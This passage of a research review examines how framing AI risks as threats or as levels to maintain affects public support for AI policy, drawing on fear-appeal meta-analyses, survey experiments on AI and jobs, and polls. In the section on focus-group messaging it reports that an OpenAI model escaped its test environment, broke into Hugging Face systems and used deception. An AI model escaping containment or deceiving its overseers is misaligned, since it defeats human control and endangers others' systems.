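Messages that said the remedy worked had effects about twice as large. Assuring people that they could carry it out made no difference (0.29 with the assurance and 0.31 without), which contradicts Witte's claim that both kinds of efficacy are necessary. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy did not do worst, although under the theory they should have. There were only 17 of them, and Bigsby and Albarracín treat the figure cautiously.

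These comparisons are between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. In 19 comparisons that varied the efficacy information within a single experiment, adding it raised the effect of a frightening message by d = 0.79. That is suspiciously large. The comparisons averaged only about 114 people each, and some set the encouraging message against one that described the remedy as useless or difficult. But one of the bigger experiments in the list by Tannenbaum and colleagues shows the same pattern. A frightening message had no effect without a statement about efficacy (−0.01, 277 people) and a large effect with one (0.81, 278 people).

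Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that people reacted most defensively to messages that combined strong fear with low efficacy, meaning little assurance that they could do anything effective about the threat. But Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no conditions in which frightening messages backfired on average, and found only that they worked less well without a statement about efficacy. Both findings can be true if some readers reject the message but more follow it.

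### From vaccines to laws

Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment, the topic closest to AI policy. Only 11 comparisons were about the environment, but they are a reason not to expect the health results to carry over to AI policy.

One likely reason for the gap is that people can protect themselves from tetanus with a single injection, but nobody can stop climate change or an AI catastrophe alone. A voter who supports a new AI law has to believe that the legislature will pass it, the government will enforce it and companies will change what they do. Someone can be sure that safety tests would prevent accidents and still doubt that any government will make companies run them.

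Surveys suggest that trust in institutions and views of existing rules affect support for AI regulation, though they cannot show cause and effect. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, people who trusted the government to regulate AI supported regulation more, while those who trusted companies to develop AI safely supported it less. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links support for legal requirements in Europe largely to whether people think existing European Union rules are adequate.

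The European result complicates campaigners' messaging. Praising existing rules may convince people that regulation works, but it may also convince them that the problem is under control and new laws are unnecessary. An effective message would have to build confidence in the proposed law without making people so confident in existing ones that they see no need for it.

### Would a target make a policy look more workable?

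A level description might raise perceived efficacy by naming a target. This is a hypothesis, and none of these experiments tests it.

Describing an AI risk as a level to maintain might change policy judgments. Readers of "Prevent AI from eroding trust in elections" cannot tell how much the government has to do or how anyone would know it had succeeded. "Keep trust at 60% or above" describes a limited task, and pollsters can check the result every year. Readers may also take a number as a sign that somebody competent has studied the problem.

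But Bigsby and Albarracín counted a message as encouraging about the remedy only if it explicitly stated that the recommended action worked, and a target such as "keep trust at 60%" contains no such statement. It may even draw attention to the lack of a plan. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues found that keeping a level in bad conditions can sound harder than improving it slightly. A level description may also cause less fear, and in Witte's theory people need to see a serious threat before they think about remedies at all.

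The target would also have to be believable. A government could promise to keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below one in a million, but nobody knows how to measure that chance, and readers who realise this may trust the promise less than a plain warning. It could instead promise that the operators of every large data centre will remain able to shut down their AI systems within ten minutes, which inspectors could test. But readers would also learn from this promise what the government would do, so any extra support might come from the remedy rather than the target.

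A fair test would separate the two. All participants would read the same forecast that fake videos will lower trust in election results, and the same government proposal for a law on labelling such videos. Half would read that the law's goal is to prevent this damage to trust, and half that its goal is to keep trust at 60% or above. Some people in each half would also read about a trial in which labels prevented most of the damage. The researchers would then ask everyone how worried they were, how likely the law was to work, whether they supported it and what they would pay for it.

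If the target by itself made the law look more workable, it should have its largest effect among people who had not read about the trial. Testing this would require a large sample. If the information about the trial had an effect of d = 0.17, detecting it would take about 540 people with the information and 540 without. Bigsby and Albarracín found a gap of that size between messages with and without a statement that the remedy works. If naming a target had half that effect, the researchers would need about 2,200 people for each of the two goals, and several times as many to find out whether the trial result changed the target's effect.

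## Political statements about AI and jobs in three countries

Voters often hear about AI risks from politicians who also promise to act on them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) imitated this situation in a survey experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Most participants read a short speech by a fictional politician about automation, AI and jobs. The researchers then asked all participants what policies they wanted and offered them a real petition to sign.

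### Three speeches

In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the effects uncertain, mentioned both possibilities, and promised to promote the technology and protect workers. A control group of 3,304 people read no speech.

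*Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI*, the preregistration by Battiston and colleagues (2024), states that the facts would stay the same and only the predicted outcomes and proposed policies would differ. But the speeches contain hardly any facts apart from the predictions, so in practice this is emphasis framing.

Most people probably already agreed with the pessimistic speech. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase the number.

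### What people wanted politicians to do

In the control group, 64% said policymakers should intervene on automation and AI. Participants also wrote two arguments for or against intervention and chose from a list of policies. The table shows how each speech changed the answers compared with the control group, in percentage points, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and occupation.

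| Answer | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Makes a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | no clear change |
| Chooses tax credits for innovation | +3.3 | +3.6 | no clear change |

The rise of 6.7 points is about d = 0.17, similar to the gap between the "social progress" and "Pandora's box" sentences in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment. The rise after the balanced speech is about d = 0.10. The fall after the optimistic speech is less certain because it is significant with the adjustments (p = 0.033) but not in a simple group comparison (p = 0.095).

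The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention even though the politician in it promised new policies, probably because readers took "intervene" to mean "restrict". When they later saw a list of policies, they were more likely than the control group to choose tax credits for innovation. A survey with only the yes-or-no question would not have shown this preference.

People could choose as many policies as they liked from a list of nine. All three speeches slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Support for only a few policies differed between the speeches. One was a tax on robots, which had more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one (p < 0.001). So the pessimistic speech made people more likely to say that politicians should do something, but it didn't clearly raise support for most of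 the specific policies more than the other speeches did.

The effects varied considerably between the three countries, although Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in all of them. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany. The balanced speech raised it by 8.5 points in Italy and 0.3 in Germany. None of the speeches had a clear effect in Germany. For both speeches, the gap between Italy and Germany is about eight points, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

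### The readers who dropped out

Participants who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly to continue the survey. The control group had no such questions. The researchers planned four groups of 2,900 but ended up with 3,304 people in the control group and between 2,650 and 2,773 in each of the others. Younger, poorer or less educated people were more likely to drop out at the questions.

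Weighting the remaining readers to match the control group on traits such as age, education and income made the results slightly stronger. But this can't correct for differences in patience. People who will reread a speech until they pass a test may also consider a list of policies more carefully, which could explain why every speech, whatever its message, seemed to raise support for redistribution and education.

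Another of the researchers' checks supports the same conclusion. When they kept only readers who had made fewer than three mistakes, most effects roughly doubled, and they suggest that their main results may therefore be too low. But the control group had no questions to get wrong, so the check compares careful readers with a group that includes careless ones too. For all three speeches, willingness to sign a petition was 2.4 to 3.4 points lower than in the main results. The drops were almost the same size even though the speeches were so different, which suggests that careful readers are less inclined to sign petitions whichever speech they read.

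Comparing the speeches with each other avoids most of this problem, because all the readers faced similar questions and the three groups did not differ significantly in characteristics. Readers of the pessimistic speech were 2.7 points more likely to want intervention than readers of the balanced one (p ≈ 0.03 by a rough calculation). Among the careful readers, the gap was 2.8 points.

### Willingness to sign a petition

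Participants could agree to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, or none. The petitions repeated the arguments of the speeches. One called for policies to promote the technology, another for policies to protect workers from it, and the third for both. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one.

| | Any petition | Promote technology | Both | Protect workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 45% | 12% | 16% | 17% |
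| Change after optimistic speech | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Change after balanced speech | −3.5 | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Change after pessimistic speech | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The balanced speech made people more likely to want policy but less willing to sign any petition. The changes in the "any petition" column are statistically clear for the optimistic speech (p = 0.017) and the balanced one (p = 0.005), but not for the pessimistic one. Some of the fall could again come from the difference between patient readers and the control group. But drop-out can't easily explain why readers of the balanced speech were 4.3 points less willing to sign than readers of the pessimistic speech (p ≈ 0.001).

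Nearly all of the 3.5-point fall came from people who would otherwise have signed the petition to promote the technology, so it is less bad than it looks for a campaigner who wants protection for workers. In the control group, 33% chose one of the two petitions that asked for workers to be protected. That share barely changed after the balanced speech (−1.4 + 1.3 = −0.1 points) and rose by 1.7 points after the pessimistic speech, though that rise could be chance.

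In the United States, the balanced speech lowered willingness to sign the petition to protect workers by 4.4 points, and the optimistic speech lowered it by 5.2. In Germany and Italy, neither speech clearly changed how many people would sign the petition.

The pessimistic speech did mobilise one group, people over 65, whose willingness to sign the petition to protect workers rose by 7.7 points. Battiston and colleagues list well over a hundred subgroup results, so some would look impressive by chance, but this one would remain significant after a correction for that many tests. Most people of that age have retired, so few can have been worried about their own jobs. The speeches also did not significantly change how likely younger participants thought they were to lose their jobs to the technology. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial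 intelligence*, argue that both self-interest and concern for society probably shape views on AI regulation. In this experiment, concern for society seems to have been the main influence.

According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, people in a University of Vienna study who read that AI would replace human labour trusted democratic institutions less, and were less willing to engage politically with AI, than people who read that it would create jobs. The result for political engagement was almost the opposite in the three-country experiment, where readers of the pessimistic speech were 3.8 points more willing to sign a petition than readers of the optimistic one.

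The two studies measured different things, and signing one petition is a narrow kind of engagement. The pessimistic speech also paired a warning that jobs would disappear with a politician's promise to protect workers. That promise might matter, because frightening messages about health work better when they come with a remedy. Testing whether the same is true here would have required a version of the speech with the warning but no promise.

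### From 43% to 3%

Across the whole sample, almost 43% of participants (about 4,900 people) said they would sign a petition. Only 320 did, which is about 3% of the sample and roughly one in fifteen of those who said they would.

Part of the gap comes from the survey's design. The researchers wanted to show the link to Change.org straight after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so participants had to go through several more pages first. By then they could collect their payment and leave. They also had to move from an anonymous survey to a public website. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would worry about standing out, but that may not have reassured everyone.

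Saying yes in a survey also costs nothing, and is as easy to go back on as the pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's game.

The petition to promote technology lost the most support between people saying they would sign and actually signing. In the control group, it accounted for 27% of those willing to sign (12 out of 45), but it received only 12% of the real signatures. The balanced petition received 52% and the petition to protect workers 36%. The balanced petition therefore got the most signatures, even though reading a balanced speech made people less willing to sign. In a later survey, people associated the balanced petition more with happiness, and less with anger and fear, than the other two. Perhaps people who hesitate to join a campaign in public are more comfortable with a text that few of their friends would object to.

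Nobody knows whether the speeches affected the real signatures. The researchers had hoped to match signatures to participants by comparing when people signed with when they finished the survey, but they could trace only clicks on the petition link. Matching might not have helped much anyway. With about 2,700 people per group and 3% of them signing, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of around 1.3 percentage points or more, which is over two-fifths of a group's signatures. An experiment on "keep" and "prevent" that measured action by signatures would need either far more people or a petition that far more people sign.

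### Optimists and pessimists

Before anyone read a speech, participants described in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs. A language model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. Most of the rest were versions of "don't know".

The speeches mostly moved people away from their earlier views. After the optimistic speech, only people who started out pessimistic became less likely to want intervention. The balanced and pessimistic speeches made people more likely to mention job losses, and most of that increase came from people who started out optimistic. This makes sense if speeches work by giving people arguments they hadn't considered.

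Willingness to sign followed a different pattern, with the overall fall coming from people without a clear opinion. Reading that experts and politicians disagree, or that the future is uncertain, may give them a reason to wait. People who started out optimistic either moved towards the balanced petition or signed nothing.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that talking about AI reduces both polarisation and people's readiness to act, which would help explain why parties in the three countries had said so little about it. That conclusion fits the optimistic and balanced speeches better than the pessimistic one, which raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and did not clearly lower willingness to sign. The results give a party little reason not to campaign on protecting workers, except that the pessimistic speech gave little advantage on specific measures.

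### Two months later

Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. They found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any of the specific policies (p > 0.30 for each).

The effects had at least shrunk, but the follow-up was too small to show that they had vanished. With about 750 people in each group, it could reliably detect only gaps of about seven percentage points or more, and the largest effect on demand for intervention in the original survey was roughly that size. If half of that effect had remained, the follow-up would probably have missed it. Much had also happened between the two surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government.

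Battiston and colleagues consider the result typical of priming, in which a text brings a subject to mind without telling people much that is new. Priming effects tend to fade sooner than the effects of information. If the researchers are right, the effect of only changing "keep" to "prevent" should fade at least as quickly as the effects of these speeches did, since the change tells readers even less. A level description that tells people 60% of adults trust election results might have a longer-lasting effect, but that would be because of the number.

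How long a framing effect needs to last depends on when people have to decide. A sentence above the signature line of a petition needs to influence readers for only a minute, but a speech in October does little for a party if voters have forgotten it by an election in January.

Half the people in the follow-up said they had become more politically active on automation and AI or soon would, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. This figure is somewhat doubtful because few of them had signed a petition.

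### How close is the balanced speech to a level description?

The balanced speech is the closest thing to a level description tested on AI policy with this many people. Like the statement "AI could raise or lower that share", it allows for both good and bad outcomes. It produced slightly less demand for intervention than the pessimistic speech, and clearly less willingness to sign.

But the balanced speech gives no present level of employment, no measurable quantity, and no minimum that the government must maintain. The politician promises to promote AI as well as protect workers, whereas someone can want to maintain employment without wanting to promote anything. A reader who dislikes AI could have refused to sign because of the promise to promote it, not because of the uncertainty.

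An invented speech shows what is missing:

> Today 75 of every 100 working-age adults have a job. AI could raise or lower that number. We will keep it at 75 or above.

Here the forecast is as uncertain as in the balanced speech, but the demand is definite. People who expect AI to create jobs and people who expect it to destroy them can agree on what the government should do if the number of jobs starts to fall, so the demand makes sense to both. If uncertainty put people off signing because they didn't know what to ask for, a minimum might persuade some of them to sign, but it would probably make little difference if they were put off because the danger no longer seemed serious.

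Researchers could test this by giving everyone the balanced forecast and changing only the promise. One group would read that the government will protect workers, another that it will prevent employment from falling below 75%, and a third that it will keep employment at 75% or above. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of including a number, and comparing the last two would show the effect of saying "keep" instead of "prevent". Each group would probably need several thousand people, because the gap between the balanced and pessimistic speeches was only 4.3 points, even though those speeches differed far more than these promises would.

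### Job scenarios in eleven countries

A larger survey suggests that many people do judge AI by something like the overall level of employment. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, October 2026) reports on 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another. The full results are in a technical report, *Beyond the Kill Switch*.

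The survey presented different scenarios for how AI would affect jobs and profits. People most favoured strict rules on AI at work when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. Support for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario affected views across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters.

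Like the speeches, the scenarios don't test wording, because they describe different outcomes. They are useful because the two descriptions imply different judgments of one of these outcomes. If AI eliminates 100,000 jobs and creates 100,000 others, a government that promised to "prevent AI from destroying jobs" has failed, while one that promised to "keep employment at or above today's level" has succeeded. The survey respondents who relaxed their demands when new jobs appeared seem closer to the second standard.

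But they can't have been counting only jobs, because they also cared whether firms made extra profit. One reading is that people will accept some job losses if the economy gains something in return, but resent losses that benefit nobody. A promise about the level of employment would not address that difference, or who gets the new jobs. A 58-year-old translator, for example, may take little comfort from vacancies for data-centre electricians.

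In both studies, mentioning new jobs went with less demand for policy. New jobs in the scenarios lowered demand for strict rules, and demand for intervention was lower after the balanced speech, which mentioned possible new jobs, than after the pessimistic one. The balanced speech did raise demand compared with reading nothing, but the scenarios were compared only with one another. Mentioning new jobs had a much milder effect in the speech, perhaps because the politician said only that they might appear, while in the scenario they did.

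Both surveys were also conducted before September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of losing control of AI and the heads of several leading companies called for stronger safeguards. Sacchi and Buzzelli therefore treat their results as a baseline. In all 11 countries, a majority already favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Where support is that high, a new description of the risk can't add many supporters, but it may have more effect on how strict people want the authority to be.

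## Which AI harms people put first

A policy can have wide support and still matter little to how people vote. The day before the November 2026 American midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described two polls. In one, 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. In the other, by AP-NORC, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Both results can hold because someone who opposes a local data centre may still choose between candidates based on living costs.

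Issue salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. Suppose 80% of voters favour licences for AI developers, but only 2% name AI as the country's most important problem. A senator who blocks the licences will disappoint most voters but lose very few votes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites earlier research that found elites and institutions shape policy more than public opinion does when an issue has low salience.

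A description of AI risk could therefore affect policy without changing anyone's opinion of a particular law, simply by moving AI up people's lists.

### How attention changes priorities

In the early 1980s, the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder and their colleague Mark Peters tested whether television news affects which problems people consider important, an effect called agenda-setting. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched newscasts on several days in one week. The researchers had secretly added stories about weaknesses in America's defences to one group's newscasts. That group ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems before the experiment and second afterwards. Defence's ranking hardly changed in the control group.

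Extra stories about inflation made no clear difference in a second experiment, probably because viewers already considered inflation extremely important. Each experiment had only a few dozen participants, but Iyengar and Kinder found the same general pattern in later experiments.

People who had seen the defence stories also gave more weight to President Carter's record on defence when judging his overall performance. Political scientists call this priming. Similarly, a voter who has seen a week of stories about AI might judge a senator more by votes on AI and less by votes on taxes.

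Iyengar and Kinder varied the subject of the news, not how the stories described it. Describing an AI risk as a threat or as a level to maintain can also change the subject, because the threat description may draw attention to AI and the level description to trust or jobs.

### Picking the best and worst of four messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI harms would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The 18 messages were split evenly across six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

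The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. On average, a person saw each of the 18 messages about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3).

If someone picks jobs as the most compelling of four messages and extinction as the least, the researchers know that this person ranks jobs above the other three and the middle two above extinction. The two choices therefore give the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

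A simple way to score each message is to subtract its "least" choices from its "most" choices. In this invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Theme of message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Inequality | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The method prevents people from calling everything very important, as they often do on rating scales. But the scores in the table have to add up to zero, so some messages will score badly even if all four are persuasive. The table could look the same whether the jobs message led 60 people to sign a petition and the extinction message led five, or the jobs message led only six and the extinction message still led five.

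### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. This fits the University of Zurich's summary of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people took tangible problems more seriously than abstract scenarios.

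People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. This fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that people of that age became more willing to sign a petition after a pessimistic speech.

A message's theme mattered more than its persuasion tactic. In messages about jobs and children, stating a risk worked better than appealing to consensus or telling a story. This mildly supports describing AI risks as threats, but the researchers did not compare that with describing them as levels to maintain.

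Each theme had three messages, so a single one could also shift the average a lot. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Three better messages about extinction might also change the order of the themes.

The test lacked a control group that saw no messages, and it didn't measure whether people changed their policy views or took action. Few of the people who said they would sign Battiston and colleagues' petitions did so. In separate focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own job, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

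The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. One works for Blue State, a communications agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue that campaigns should start from everyday harms. Their ranking may still be right, but it would be more convincing if independent researchers found the same order with other messages.

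### Harms that were missing from the list

The six themes did not include misinformation or damage to elections, so neither could come first. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked people about 16 concerns and got a different order. People worried noticeably more about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control than about the other concerns.

The results of Clearer Thinking's study also raise a doubt about one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations, that people respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. In the study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct experimental evidence for this explanation for AI.

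The two studies asked different questions, so both rankings could be right. A parent may think misinformation is the greater danger to the country but be quicker to sign a petition about chatbots for children. The trust example could therefore do poorly in a study of worry but well in a study of action, or the reverse.

### What FrameWorks measured and what it published

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Unlike the MaxDiff test, these experiments, described in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), had a control group. The control group went straight to the questions, while the other participants first read one of 32 short texts, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds.

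The questions covered most of the relevant policy judgments. Participants rated policies such as independent audits of training data, and were told that some of the policies might raise taxes. They also answered questions about collective efficacy, the belief that society can solve a problem together. On salience, participants in the first survey ranked bias in AI against five other digital problems, such as online harassment, and those in the third said how urgently the government should act to reduce harm from AI.

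But FrameWorks has published experimental results only for how well people understood AI and its biases. Two texts about the people who build and run AI systems reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with the control group. A text describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases had a clear effect only when it also mentioned who holds power. That version raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%, compared with 1.75% for the version that didn't mention power.

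It is therefore unknown which texts, if any, raised policy support, collective efficacy or salience. Some interviewees who read that AI "amplifies" bias then suggested more government regulation, but interviews can't show how common that response would be.

The experiments were also rather small for so many texts. If FrameWorks divided participants evenly, about 225 people read each text, enough to reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.26 or more. With 32 texts and five sets of questions, about eight of the 160 comparisons with the control group would pass FrameWorks' 5% threshold by chance.

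Publishing the remaining results would still be worthwhile, because some of the texts in the second survey resemble the two descriptions. A "vision" text described a future in which AI benefits the public and rules keep companies from doing harm. A "critique" text described a present in which companies put profits first and face few rules. The match is imperfect, because the vision text describes a better future rather than a current level to maintain, and the two texts contain different claims. But comparing them would give some idea of whether describing a good state or a bad one raises policy support more.

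In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, FrameWorks' chief executive, Kendall-Taylor (2026), goes further and argues that describing AI as unstoppable weakens demand for regulation because people see no point in trying to control it. If so, "AI will erode public trust" would probably win less support for regulation than "keep public trust where it is", because the first makes the damage sound certain while the second implies that somebody can prevent it. The argument is plausible and agrees with the research on fear and remedies, but the article gives no experimental figures for it.

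### A real incident instead of executives' warnings

The FrameWorks Institute reports that defining AI as data processing without consciousness calmed its focus group participants' fears that AI might take over. Engagious, an American research firm, took almost the opposite approach, trying to find out how to make such dangers believable.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it. The message began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes and six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis.

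In the first round, the message supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident, and participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as implausible.

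The change probably had more to do with the new fact than with the style of the message. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. But Engagious also replaced the message's claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious gives no participant numbers or scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

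More surprisingly, people in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Making the danger more believable therefore couldn't have raised support much, though it might have made the policies seem more urgent. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. If that holds more widely, a text that proposes a kill switch could persuade more conservatives than one that states only a goal, however it describes the risk.

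### AI's rank in 2026

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 57% were concerned when asked about AI's effect on jobs.

By the following spring, AI had entered the top ten fears in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans for the first time. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Fear of AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

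AI ranked much lower in surveys about voting. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026), an April 2026 survey, senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% chose AI and data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. These are guesses about voters, but later polls of the public are consistent with this. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in a Gallup poll published on 29 October (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

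Fear and voting priorities differ, which explains part of the gap. A person can be terrified of another world war without knowing which candidate would make one less likely. The lists also differ. Chapman University asked separately about AI's effects on politics, the economy, the environment, work and relationships, while the list for congressional staff had a single entry for AI and data centres. Someone whose main worry is losing a job to AI could reasonably choose "the economy" from the second list, and that answer would not be counted under AI.

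Questions that pollsters repeat over time give clearer evidence that concern has grown. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact also grew over the past year. If the pollsters kept the same wording, it can't explain these increases. A change in how journalists and politicians describe AI still could, as could people's own experience of AI at work.

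### Did events push AI up the list?

The Hugging Face incident and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September cannot explain the Chapman University result, because Chapman collected its data before both. Nor did they make AI a leading election issue, since it still ranked well below living costs in the AP-NORC poll reported in November. They may have raised its rank by a few places, for example from fifteenth to tenth, but none of these surveys asked the same ranking question shortly before and shortly after each event, which would be needed to find out.

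Internet searches give a rough idea of how events affect public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when scientists and company heads signed the extinction statement, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI suicide" rose much more at the same time.

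This suggests that a concrete case with a named victim draws more attention than a statement by experts. But Google shows searches as a share of the highest peak on the chart, so a large peak for one term can hide smaller changes in another. People also search for subjects out of curiosity, without giving them more importance when they vote.

Another reason the events and the wording are hard to separate is that they appear together. News of an AI system escaping its test environment already describes a threat. A journalist could instead report the incident as a fall in the share of AI systems that operators can reliably contain, but few would, and nobody has measured that share.

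### Naming trust or jobs instead of AI

Unlike "AI will erode public trust," the statement "Keep public trust at or above where it is now" doesn't mention AI. If agenda-setting works here as it did with television news, the second statement should make people rank trust in public institutions higher but have little effect on where they rank AI.

Researchers who counted only mentions of AI would then conclude that the level description had failed, even if it had made people more anxious to protect elections, so they would need to count mentions of both AI and elections. They would also need many participants because so few people name AI as the most important problem. Detecting a rise from 3% to 5%, for example, would take about 1,500 people in each group.

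Whether shifting attention elsewhere helps depends on how much people already care about the quantity. Answers from congressional staff roughly indicate that level of concern.

| Level to maintain | Issue it would probably belong to | Staff who put that issue in voters' top three |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The economy | 74% |
| Trust in election results | Voting rights and protecting democracy | 5% |
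| Human control over AI | AI and data centres | 6% |

A promise to keep employment at its present level would address an issue voters already care about. It might also help with the problem Trippenbach and colleagues found in their focus groups, because people can retrain but can't maintain national employment alone. A promise about trust in elections would gain little if the staff are right. But they may be wrong, since Americans ranked AI's harm to politics third among their fears and corrupt government officials first.

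Human control is the hardest of the three to place. Some people in the focus groups saw AI as part of a wider loss of control to employers and rich technology companies. Safety researchers usually mean something narrower by control, which is being able to correct an AI system or switch it off. A policy to "keep humans in control" could therefore appeal to people who want something quite different from what it would deliver.

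Even a successful level description could cause problems through priming. Voters who think about employment will judge a government by the employment rate, which depends on interest rates and trade as well as AI. A minister could get credit for a year of high employment without having done anything about AI, or lose an election despite sensible AI laws because of a recession that started abroad.

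Describing risks as levels could also divide the demand for AI policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worries about jobs, children and mental health will combine into support for general rules, much as air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment", but they present this only as a possibility. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which would help against many dangers, or it could lead only to age limits. If campaigners describe each risk as a separate level and leave AI out, the labour ministry may deal with employment and the election authority with trust, and neither has much reason to test AI systems before release. Naming AI as the cause and the level as the goal, as in "keep employment at 75% or above as AI spreads", would at least keep the connection visible.

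## Poll questions about keeping control and keeping a lead

Pollsters have asked Americans about keeping humans in control of AI and about keeping the country's lead in it. Some of their questions read like descriptions of a threat and others like descriptions of a level to maintain. The questions usually also differ in what they propose, so comparing the answers usually can't isolate the effect of the description.

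### Three statements about control

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that polls voters about AI and argues for safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with three statements. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wordings.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As AI grows more powerful, "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems", and "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed" | 84% | 7% | 10% |
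| Companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | 86% | 6% | 9% |

The first statement is a threat description. The third is closer to a level description, since it describes something people should always be able to do. Agreement was 84% and 86%, which might suggest that the two descriptions work equally well.

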